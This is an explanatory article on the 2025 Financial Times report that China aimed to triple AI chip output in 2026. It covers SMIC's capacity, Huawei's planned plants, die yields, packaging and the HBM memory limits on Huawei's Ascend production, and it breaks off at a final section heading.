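# The 2025 Financial Times report that China would triple AI chip output in 2026

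## What the Financial Times reported and what "triple" could mean

On 27 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's chipmakers were seeking to triple the country's output of artificial intelligence (AI) processors in 2026. De Sa-Mota (2025), writing in the market news digest *AI Daily*, credits the story to Zijing Wu. Part of the increase would come from three new plants serving the electronics company Huawei, and more would come from an expansion at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The newspaper has a paywall, so most readers learned of the claim through a Reuters wire story or short summaries such as investingLive's *China seeks to triple output of AI chips*.

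### AI chips and the companies that make them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training or running AI models. The finished product is a package containing one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Most leading designs also include several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the dies. The memory has to be close and fast because the processor repeatedly reads the model's parameters from it and sits idle while waiting for data.

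Different companies usually do different parts of this work. A designer such as Nvidia or Huawei designs the circuits. A foundry, which manufactures chips for other firms, etches them onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. Some dies are defective, and the share that works is called the yield. A memory maker supplies the HBM, and a packaging plant joins the parts, losing a few more units in the process. Engineers usually state the size of a chip plant, or fab, in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month.

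Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, which MERICS, a German research institute on China, calls the domestic standard. Its main model in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two large dies. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes most Chinese AI chips on a 7-nanometre-class process. The number refers to a manufacturing generation, which is now old. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's leading foundry, began mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018, and SMIC shipped its first such chips in 2022, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

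### The export controls in force in August 2025

So much depends on SMIC because of US policy. In May 2019 the US government moved to cut Huawei off from American chips, software and chipmaking technology, according to the Financial Times' *Huawei’s big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*. In 2020 US sanctions barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia's Void in China* (2025). Chinese foundries also cannot buy the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced tools for printing circuits. Japan and the Netherlands have tightened their own rules on chipmaking equipment alongside the United States, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). Many analysts thought 7 nanometres was about the limit for older machines.

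Other US rules restrict the chips that Nvidia may sell to Chinese customers, and these rules were changing in the weeks around the report. Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market was the H20, which had reduced performance. Tomás explains in *China aims to triple AI chip output* that Washington had recently eased its restrictions on the H20, and that Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China in return for export licences. Nvidia was also preparing a stronger chip for China, tentatively named the B30A.

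By then Chinese authorities had reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to pause purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips during a national security review, and had instructed state-owned computing centres to get more than half of their chips from domestic makers. Caixin (2025) reported that by October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, which he blamed on US controls. Chinese buyers therefore increasingly needed domestic chips, which MERICS judged were then worse and less plentiful than Western ones.

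### The plants, SMIC and the smaller designers

The most concrete part of Wu's story was its timetable, in which one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI processors would begin production as early as the end of 2025 and two more would follow in 2026. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025), the three together could surpass the current output of comparable lines at SMIC "once fully ramped". The qualifier matters because a new chip plant starts with poor yields and only a small part of its equipment, and takes many months to reach full production. None of the summaries gives a date by which these three would do so.

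SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. Huawei was the largest customer for that capacity, and Wu expected the expansion to leave more for Cambricon, MetaX and Biren, three smaller Chinese designers that had been competing with Huawei for the same wafers. An executive quoted in *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA, said Chinese designers used to turn to TSMC or Samsung by default and now all rely on domestic manufacturers.

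Chinese chipmakers were also raising money. Cambricon had won approval to raise about $600 million, and four smaller companies, including Biren and MetaX, had raised roughly $3 billion ahead of planned stock market listings. An executive at a Chinese chipmaker told the newspaper that domestic supply would soon stop being a problem, given the capacity due in 2026. Oninvest's *China wants to triple output of AI chips in race with US* includes the remark in translation. The remark shows what people in the industry expected, though an executive whose company sells chips has reason to reassure buyers.

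### DeepSeek's number format and Chinese memory

Wu also described an effort to get more computing out of each chip. A week earlier DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose models had become the country's best known, had announced that its latest model used FP8, a number format suited to the next generation of domestic chips. FP8 stores each number in eight bits instead of the usual sixteen. This halves the memory and data traffic that each number needs, and lets a chip with the right circuits perform more operations per second, but it makes the numbers less precise. To limit the loss of precision, groups of FP8 numbers share a scaling factor, which DeepSeek chose to store as a power of two to keep the circuits simple.

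DeepSeek did not say which chips it meant. Wu named Huawei's 910D and Cambricon's 690 as the leading products that fitted the format. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 chips would add support for FP8.

DeepSeek had run small trials on Chinese chips but still trained its models on Nvidia clusters. In September, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Western hardware still produced most of DeepSeek's output for users, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model.

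The report was optimistic about memory. CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, was testing samples of HBM3, which is one generation behind the memory in Nvidia's current products, and planned to launch it in 2026, according to the Chinese-language account by 段智恆 for the financial news site cnyes. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control the world market, and US export rules restrict what all three may sell to China. Analysts soon came to see memory as a tighter limit on AI chip output than the processor plants.

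### Who said so, and who denied it

Wu attributes the timetable for the plants to two unnamed people with knowledge of the plans, and 段 attributes the doubling at SMIC to the same sources. The origin of the headline figure is less clear. Oninvest credits the tripling to the newspaper's sources, while the Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today, *China aims to triple AI chip output, reducing Nvidia’s dependency* (2025), attributes it only to the newspaper. This matters somewhat because a person may know the schedule of a plant that serves Huawei but have only a rough idea of national output.

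No company confirmed any of the report. Oninvest reported that SMIC, Cambricon, DeepSeek, CXMT, Biren and MetaX declined to comment to the Financial Times. Huawei and SMIC did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Huawei told the Financial Times that it had no plans to launch its own plants and gave no further details. Wu had written that the plants would serve Huawei and that their ownership was unclear. Both accounts can be true if another company owns the plants.

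The Financial Times had described a similar arrangement in an earlier investigation, which TrendForce summarised. It reported on three chip facilities in Guanlan, near Huawei's headquarters, and attributed one to Huawei and the other two to SiCarrier and SwaySure, start-ups with close links to the company. None of the summaries makes clear whether these are the same three plants as in the August story. A few weeks after the denial, SemiAnalysis stated that Huawei was building its own fabs. In June 2026, the Financial Times wrote of dedicated Huawei manufacturing lines "launching this year" but did not say who owned them.

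On 28 August, the day after the Financial Times published its report, SMIC's shares rose 10.76% in Hong Kong and 17.45% in Shanghai. The Standard linked the jump to the planned doubling of 7-nanometre capacity. But the shares had already gained about 10% in Hong Kong on 22 August, the day after DeepSeek released its new model, according to Tiger Brokers. Cambricon had also just published record half-year results, with revenue up more than 4,000% to 2.88 billion yuan (about $400 million). The rise on 28 August is therefore evidence of general enthusiasm for Chinese chips, but only weak evidence that traders had any independent reason to believe the report about the plants.

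### An aim of the industry

Wu wrote that chipmakers were "seeking" to triple output. Nobody estimated how likely they were to succeed, and no ministry had published the tripling as a target.

That week the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster adoption of AI. On 29 August Zhang Kailin, an official of the state planning commission, told reporters that the authorities would prevent "disorderly competition" among provinces rushing into the sector, as Fortune (2025) reported. Beijing plainly wanted more domestic chips, and its purchasing rules and subsidies served that end, but it did not publicly commit that week to tripling AI chip output in 2026.

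Later coverage blurred the distinction. Simonetta wrote in *Chip and AI, China accelerates and aims to triple production by 2026* that Beijing aimed to triple national capacity, naming the government instead of the companies and capacity instead of output. Oninvest dated the tripling to 2025, evidently by mistake.

### Four ways to count a tripling

According to 段, output would rise *to* three times its level, not *by* three times. The summaries give no baseline, so this multiple cannot be converted into a number of chips. "Output" can also refer to several quantities that do not necessarily change together.

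**Monthly capacity** fits the details of the report best. If SMIC's 2025 capacity on the relevant lines is one unit, doubling it gives two, and three new plants that together match the original lines add one more. The total is three times the starting capacity, or slightly more if the new plants exceed SMIC's old lines, as the sources thought they could. No summary states that Wu or the sources reached the figure this way, and the calculation assumes that SMIC had practically all of China's suitable capacity at the start. It also applies only once every line is full, which may be well after December 2026.

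A year's production lags behind such a peak. Suppose that capacity stays at one unit a month through 2025, then climbs steadily to three by the end of 2026. Capacity averages two units a month over 2026, so the plants start twice as many wafers as in 2025. If each wafer takes three months to process, they finish only about 1.6 times as many. An industry could therefore triple its capacity by the end of the year and still fall far short of tripling its output for that year.

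The number of **dies made in China** depends on the number of wafers, but better yields give more working dies per wafer and larger dies give fewer. Since 7-nanometre lines also make phone processors, a foundry can raise its output of AI dies without a new plant by moving wafers from phones to AI.

Most readers would understand output to mean **finished chips in calendar 2026**, which are what customers can buy. The number of dies is a poor guide to the number of finished chips. According to IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers, Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei could have up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026 and planned to make about 600,000 finished 910C chips, roughly double the 2025 figure. Part of the gap exists because each 910C takes two dies. The die figure also included stock already on hand, so it did not measure a year's manufacturing. A company can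 ship chips made from old dies, including dies from a foreign foundry, and can hold new dies in a warehouse because it has no memory to package with them.

**Total computing power** is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would offer the same performance on paper. If China makes twice as many chips and each is one and a half times as powerful, total computing power triples while the number of chips only doubles. The research organisation Epoch AI uses computing power to compare Huawei's production with Nvidia's. It expects Huawei's main constraint to begin shifting from memory supply to the performance of each chip by 2028. The result also depends on the number format used. A new chip with circuits for FP8 may show a large gain over its predecessor in eight-bit arithmetic but a much smaller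 one in sixteen-bit.

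## Processor wafers: the new plants and SMIC

A processor die begins as one small area of a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a circuit pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface and deposit new material, repeating the cycle many times. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines. Its older deep ultraviolet machines cannot print the finest 7-nanometre-class features in one exposure, so it splits the layers containing them across several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. Finally, the plant tests the dies, cuts up the wafer and discards the dies that failed.

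Four numbers determine how many working dies come out:

**good dies = wafer starts × share allotted to AI chips × dies per wafer × yield**

### A worked example for the Ascend 910C

Epoch AI puts each of the 910C's two dies at about 665 square millimetres. By area alone a wafer would hold 106 of them, but rectangles do not fit neatly into a circle, and a standard correction for the edge leaves about 80. Suppose that SMIC starts 45,000 advanced wafers a month, which was SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2025, and gives 15% of them to AI chips. That makes 6,750 wafers, close to the 7,000 a month that Morgan Stanley estimated for 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The bank expected a yield of 30% by the end of that year. The formula then gives:

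45,000 × 0.15 × 80 × 0.30 = 162,000 good dies a month

That is enough for 81,000 chips a month with two dies each. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that roughly 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, according to a CSIS passage reproduced by SemiWiki. At that rate, Huawei could finish about 61,000 chips a month, or 730,000 a year, if it had enough memory for them.

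The table keeps the 45,000 wafers and the 80 dies per wafer, and changes only the yield and the share allotted to AI chips.

| Yield | 15% of wafers | 30% of wafers | 45% of wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 108,000 dies a month | 216,000 | 324,000 |
| 30% | 162,000 | 324,000 | 486,000 |
| 50% | 270,000 | 540,000 | 810,000 |

The highest figure is seven and a half times the lowest, and reaching it would require no new machines. Yield and allotment also affect each other. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, and Epoch AI calculates that a process yielding 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% on a die of 800 square millimetres. SemiAnalysis gives this as one reason phone processors made better business sense for SMIC, which devoted relatively little of its capacity to Ascend in 2025.

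Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres each for the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks this was probably to improve yield. If defects occur evenly across the wafer, a process that yields 30% at the old size would yield about 48% at the new one, and each wafer would give about 69 good dies instead of 24. The number of good dies would nearly triple, but the total area of working silicon, a better guide to computing power, would rise by only about 70%.

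But Huawei changed the manufacturing process at the same time. SMIC makes the 950PR, the first version of the chip, on a denser process called N+3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Most Chinese designers use the older N+2. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) estimated yields of around 20% on N+3, without giving a die size. At that yield, a wafer would produce about 29 good smaller dies, hardly more than before.

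### Why the capacity estimates conflict

SMIC does not publish its 7-nanometre capacity. In a Nikkei Asia report that KrASIA republished, an executive said SMIC does not explicitly call any of its facilities "advanced". Outsiders have to rely on equipment purchases and unnamed sources. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* quotes the industry sources that CSIS used, and The National (2025) reported an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies.

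| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS's sources | March 2025 | SMIC's target for 7 nm at the end of 2025 | 50,000 |
| Jefferies | June 2025 | SMIC's advanced capacity in 2025 | nearly 50,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 by end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | China's output of "relatively advanced" chips | under 20,000, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years |

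The newest figure is less than half the others, although it covers the whole country. Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and output, since a line with room for 45,000 wafers can process far fewer. The three higher figures are also forecasts or targets from before the end of 2025, and SMIC may have missed them. CSIS's sources said SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month, including its 14-nanometre lines. That is only an upper limit, because SMIC also needed etching, deposition and inspection tools.

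The estimates also differ in what they count. Tom's Hardware gives a range of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for everything at 22 nanometres and below, which is hard to reconcile with 45,000 at 7 nanometres alone. Nikkei's text does not state a period for its wafer counts, though Tom's Hardware reads them as monthly.

No published source reconciles these numbers. Morgan Stanley's 7,000 AI wafers a month would be about 16% of a capacity of 45,000, but at least 35% of Nikkei's figure. If Nikkei's figure is right, SMIC has much less room to raise AI output by shifting wafers away from phone chips.

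### Could the parts add up to three?

The inferred route to tripling capacity requires SMIC to double its own capacity, the new plants to match SMIC's original capacity and every line to run full. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to grow by only a third in 2026, from 45,000 wafers to 60,000, and to remain short of double in 2027. Tripling 45,000 gives 135,000, so the new plants would have to supply the other 75,000, more than SMIC itself. The goal Nikkei reported is a fivefold increase, but its deadline falls between early 2027 and early 2028, and the plan includes other manufacturers.

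Analysts also disagree about SMIC's access to equipment. SemiAnalysis argued that Chinese companies had stockpiled tools because Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls months late or never. It also said that ASML could still legally ship machines capable of 7-nanometre work to some SMIC sites. TrendForce was more pessimistic. It pointed to restrictions on key equipment and spare parts, and found that the switch to Chinese-made tools was making production lines less stable. An executive at a foreign supplier to SMIC told Nikkei that a quick expansion would be difficult.

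### Eight months from wafer to chip

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about six months to turn a new wafer into finished dies and two more for packaging and module assembly, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. TSMC needs 90 to 100 days for the wafer and another 30 to 60 for packaging. SMIC's process requires many exposures, which explains part of the delay, and the company may also have too few of the better lithography machines.

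On this estimate, wafers started after about April 2026 yield no finished chips that year. The chips finished in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between roughly May 2025 and April 2026. If a Huawei plant opened on schedule at the end of 2025, it could contribute about four months of wafers, at the poor yields of a new line. The two plants due in 2026 could contribute only if they opened by April.

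In the earlier example, where capacity climbs steadily from one unit to three during 2026, a three-month delay left finished output at about 1.6 times the 2025 level. An eight-month delay leaves it at only about 1.1 times. Output would be higher if yields improved, if AI chips got a larger share of capacity, or if there were a stock of existing dies, which need only the two months of packaging.

### How many chips Huawei could make

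At a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, said Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", according to The National. This was an upper limit, but it became widely known as an estimate of 200,000 chips. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), for example, reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000".

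SemiAnalysis called the figure "significantly off the mark". It estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, and that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced wafers would be enough for more than a million dies. The formula supports the second estimate, giving just over a million dies a year from 8% of 45,000 wafers a month at a 30% yield. The shipment estimate is less direct evidence about Chinese manufacturing because it includes chips with TSMC dies.

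JP Morgan's estimate is much closer to Kessler's. The bank expected Chinese plants to make 600,000 to 650,000 large dies for Huawei in 2025. At two dies per chip and a 75% packaging yield, that would be enough for roughly 225,000 to 245,000 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million single-die 910Bs. That is about 2.5 million dies, or about four times JP Morgan's figure, so much of the disagreement is about SMIC's allotment and yields.

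By December 2025, US officials who approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China had reportedly considered a far higher estimate, that Huawei would have the capacity to make "a few million" 910C chips in 2026. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), disputed this in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, doubting that China could make the chip at scale without foreign parts. The think tank CFR treated two million Huawei AI chips in 2026 as a very aggressive assumption. Low estimates could be used to argue that export controls were working, and high ones to argue against withholding Nvidia's chips.

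Bloomberg's sources said in September 2025 that Huawei planned for less than a tripling, from up to one million dies in 2025 to up to 1.6 million in 2026 (Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). The 600,000 910Cs planned for 2026 would use 1.2 million dies, and 100,000 units of a four-die successor would use the rest. Both years' totals relied on Huawei's inventory and its internal yield estimates. The same sources called the reported target of tripling Chinese chip production unrealistic, partly because yields were disappointing.

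### The stock of dies from TSMC

A large part of that inventory came from Taiwan. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought the wafers in 2024 for about $500 million through a shell company called Sophgo. The dies fit both the 910B and the 910C, and would make about 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses, more than Huawei planned to make in 2025 and 2026 together.

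Physical evidence supports the account. According to Moolenaar's letter, the analysis firm TechInsights reported in October 2025 that the 910C contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the rest in 2026.

This makes 2025 an awkward baseline. Suppose Huawei packaged a million dies that year, 600,000 made in China and 400,000 from the stock. If Chinese plants tripled their output in 2026 and the stock was gone, Huawei would have 1.8 million dies, only 1.8 times as many as in 2025.

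JP Morgan forecast 800,000 to 850,000 locally made dies for Huawei in 2026, about half of what Huawei's plan required. Either the remaining stock had to cover the difference or the bank was underestimating SMIC's output.

### The contest for SMIC's wafers

Huawei shares SMIC with other designers that depend on the N+2 process, including Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin, according to TrendForce. Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that 15 companies were seeking SMIC's 7-nanometre-class capacity by July 2026. They considered that capacity a more immediate limit than the ability to design chips.

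Two people told Nikkei that, besides price, central and local governments help decide how much capacity each designer receives. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon and T-Head. Moolenaar's letter cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the government was rationing SMIC's output in Huawei's favour.

Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. That was about three and a half times the 142,000 chips the company expected to make in 2025, a figure Tom's Hardware reported separately. TrendForce doubted that SMIC could supply the wafers until it improved both capacity and yields. The 690 was still in testing in December 2025, and TrendForce thought mass production might slip to the second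 half of 2026.

JP Morgan was more optimistic about Cambricon, forecasting that the company's supply of large chips from SMIC would rise from 25,000–30,000 in 2025 to 300,000–350,000 in 2026. The 2025 figure is far below 142,000, perhaps because it leaves out smaller chips and those from other foundries. If each Cambricon chip counts as one die, JP Morgan's estimates for Huawei and Cambricon together grow from about 650,000 dies to 1.15 million, a factor of 1.8. Cambricon's large increase adds little to the national total because the company started so small.

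### What became of the three plants

There is no firm information on whether the three Huawei plants opened, who runs them or what they make. The three buildings at Guanlan, which the Financial Times described in May 2025, do not closely match three processor plants. SiCarrier mainly makes chipmaking equipment and SwaySure makes memory, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. If these were the plants in the August story, at least one was probably not meant to make processors.

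In May 2025, DIGITIMES relayed South Korean reports that Huawei directly or indirectly controlled seven chip companies with 11 plants between them. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) notes that Huawei denies this network exists. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources described two candidates for making advanced processors. PengXinWei, in Shenzhen, was a research base with pilot lines. Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city government, was aiming for chips more advanced than 10 nanometres. Neither was described as mass-producing AI chips.

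The best evidence that the first Huawei plant did not start on time came in March 2026, when Reuters reported that SMIC was still the only Chinese company able to make 7-nanometre chips (carried by Dawn as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, 2026). The plant should have been running for about three months by then. It may have been late or using an older process. SMIC could also have been operating it, in which case both reports would be right.

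The same story described a new 7-nanometre line at Huali, Hua Hong Group's contract chipmaking arm, which was developing the process with Huawei's help. Huali planned a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Biren was preparing a test chip there, so the line does not appear to be one of the plants reserved for Huawei. If JP Morgan's eight-month figure applies to this line, wafers started at the end of 2026 would not become finished chips until the summer of 2027.

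Later reports added little about processors. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware still described two dedicated Huawei plants as being added, with unclear ownership. The clearest factory news that summer was about memory. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) reported that Huawei was working with SwaySure and the Chinese government on a plant in Shenzhen. In September *AI半導体量産に走る「ファーウェイ」* (2026), in the Japanese magazine FACTA, said that Huawei had begun moving to open manufacturing sites. At its annual conference that month, Huawei acknowledged that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

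## Memory: the limit analysts stressed

A processor die that passes its tests still needs memory to become an AI chip. Most AI work needs a much faster connection to that memory than an ordinary circuit board provides.

### How high-bandwidth memory is built

HBM starts as DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The manufacturer grinds DRAM wafers until they are tens of microns thick, makes vertical holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to carry signals and power. It then stacks the dies and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps. A packaging plant places the finished stacks beside the processor on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. Epoch AI explains that thousands of short connections run between the memory and the processor.

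The 910C has 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The stacks China had stockpiled held 16 GB each, so every 910C needs eight.

### The foreign stockpile

On 2 December 2024, the US announced limits on selling certain advanced HBM to China and required full compliance by 31 December. The limits apply to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

Chinese buyers stocked up before the deadline. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, out of 11.4 million it supplied directly. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million. Press reports had predicted the controls for months, and Samsung had memory to sell because it had failed to win orders from Western makers of AI chips.

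Some HBM still arrived after the deadline. SemiAnalysis alleged that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. It believed this trade had stopped by September 2025 but thought there could be others like it.

### The forecast that output would fall

SemiAnalysis argued that month that memory had replaced SMIC's wafers as the main limit on Huawei. Its case rests on two divisions by eight:

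**13,000,000 foreign stacks ÷ 8 = 1,625,000 910Cs**

**2,000,000 Chinese stacks ÷ 8 = 250,000 910Cs**

The first figure covers the whole stockpile, much of which Huawei had already used. SemiAnalysis expected the rest to run out around the end of 2025. The second is SemiAnalysis's forecast for the Chinese maker CXMT in 2026. The firm estimated that this would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, though 300,000 would take 2.4 million stacks. Neither calculation accounts for packages that fail. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, 2 million stacks would be enough for only 200,000 chips.

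SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025. It concluded that, "assuming no smuggling", China would make fewer in 2026. It thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs that year with unlimited HBM.

CXMT had plenty of ordinary memory capacity, more than 250,000 wafers a month, but had not installed the equipment to convert those lines to HBM. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that put CXMT's HBM allocation at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 a month at the end of 2026.

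China's requests in trade talks with Washington supported the analysts' emphasis on memory. It asked for looser controls on HBM, but not for access to TSMC or for lithography machines. This evidence is not conclusive, because negotiators may ask for what they expect to get as well as for what they need most.

SemiAnalysis also considered whether Huawei could use slower memory, either GDDR, which is common in graphics cards, or LPDDR, which is common in phones. It judged both unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them on a large scale.

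### One processor die, two kinds of memory

Ten days later, Huawei announced a chip with cheaper memory. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote speech at the company's annual conference, described two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor die. The 950PR, due in early 2026, would have low-cost memory called HiBL 1.0. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter, would have faster memory called HiZQ 2.0.

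The division follows the two stages in which a language model answers a request. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. It can process many words in parallel, so the chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations, and arithmetic speed matters most. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip has to read the parameters again, along with stored results from the text so far, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model can write. Huawei intended the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training.

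Xu called both memories HBM, but Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR. In a photograph said to show the chip, the memory modules appear to sit too far from the processor dies for HBM, and the chip's memory speed is closer to LPDDR's. CXMT was already making LPDDR in volume in early 2026, when its HBM output was very small. Epoch AI says CXMT may instead have designed a custom memory for Huawei. Huawei has not settled the question, but with either memory it could make hundreds of thousands of chips without using scarce HBM.

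The saving has a large cost in decode. The 950PR can read 1.6 terabytes (TB) a second from its memory, half the rate of the older 910C, while the 950DT can read 4 TB a second. Suppose that a chip must read 80 GB to produce each token for one user:

| Chip | Memory speed | Time to read 80 GB | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 1.6 TB/s | 50 milliseconds | 20 |
| 910C | 3.2 TB/s | 25 milliseconds | 40 |
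| 950DT | 4 TB/s | 20 milliseconds | 50 |

Operators can read the parameters once to serve many users, which raises any chip's total output, but the chip must still read each user's stored results from memory. Counts in H100-equivalents don't reflect the difference in memory between the two versions of the 950, because both have the same peak arithmetic speed.

### Where the memory for 2026 comes from

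Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. Its central estimates add up to 1.5 million:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
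| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The 950PRs make up half of the units but, at the speeds above, less than a third of the combined memory bandwidth. Their unit count is also the least independent of the four, since Epoch AI took it from a press report of Huawei's own shipping plan.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei used four stacks in each of 300,000 910Bs and eight in each of 610,000 910Cs. That is about 6.1 million stacks in working chips, or 7.6 million including those lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 910Cs in 2026, after similar losses. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it assumes that some of the 910Cs made in 2025 used smuggled HBM, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

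Smuggling therefore accounts for 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips, and this is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI calls it "highly speculative" and treats it as a scenario. With no count of the smuggled stacks, Epoch AI assumed that any monthly revenue above a normal level at CoAsia and Faraday came from smuggled HBM, and converted that money to memory at $15 per GB. The extra revenue could have had another cause, and smugglers may use other companies. The price is also uncertain, since HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If the true price were $45 per GB, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, enough for about 27,000 950DTs instead of 80,000.

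### CXMT's HBM in autumn 2026

Later news also makes the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look uncertain. The 950DT needs HBM3-generation memory or better, and in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, Mujtaba relayed a report that CXMT had delayed its HBM3 to the second half of 2026.

CXMT was meanwhile working on the next generation, HBM3E. *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, in The Information, first reported that the company was making small quantities. *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, in Tom's Hardware, described this as risk production, or trial manufacturing before a process is fully proven, and said mass production was possible in 2027.

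In late October, two people familiar with the plans gave Reuters more detail. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one of the sources said the company expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips were usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix. Because the chips are stacked, even a small failure rate per layer greatly lowers the yield. If one bad layer ruins a stack of eight, a yield of 25% means each layer succeeds about 84% of the time, while 70% requires about 96%. In testing, CXMT's product also performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E.

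This production came too late to add much to output in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that an AI chip is finished five months after work starts on its HBM wafer, so chips finished by the end of December contain memory from wafers started by about the end of July. Large numbers of 950DTs with Chinese memory would need HBM that CXMT or XMC was already making by then. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Huawei was nevertheless shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. It may have a domestic supplier that outsiders have missed, or may be using foreign memory.

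Huawei also plans to disclose an HBM design with data connections twice as dense as those in the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). A better design would not by itself solve CXMT's problem of making enough working stacks.

Rising prices are further evidence of a shortage. By September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon had raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had made similar increases. Reuters' sources said CXMT was going ahead despite poor yields because Chinese designers could not get enough advanced memory to increase output.

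### Why the number of chips could still rise

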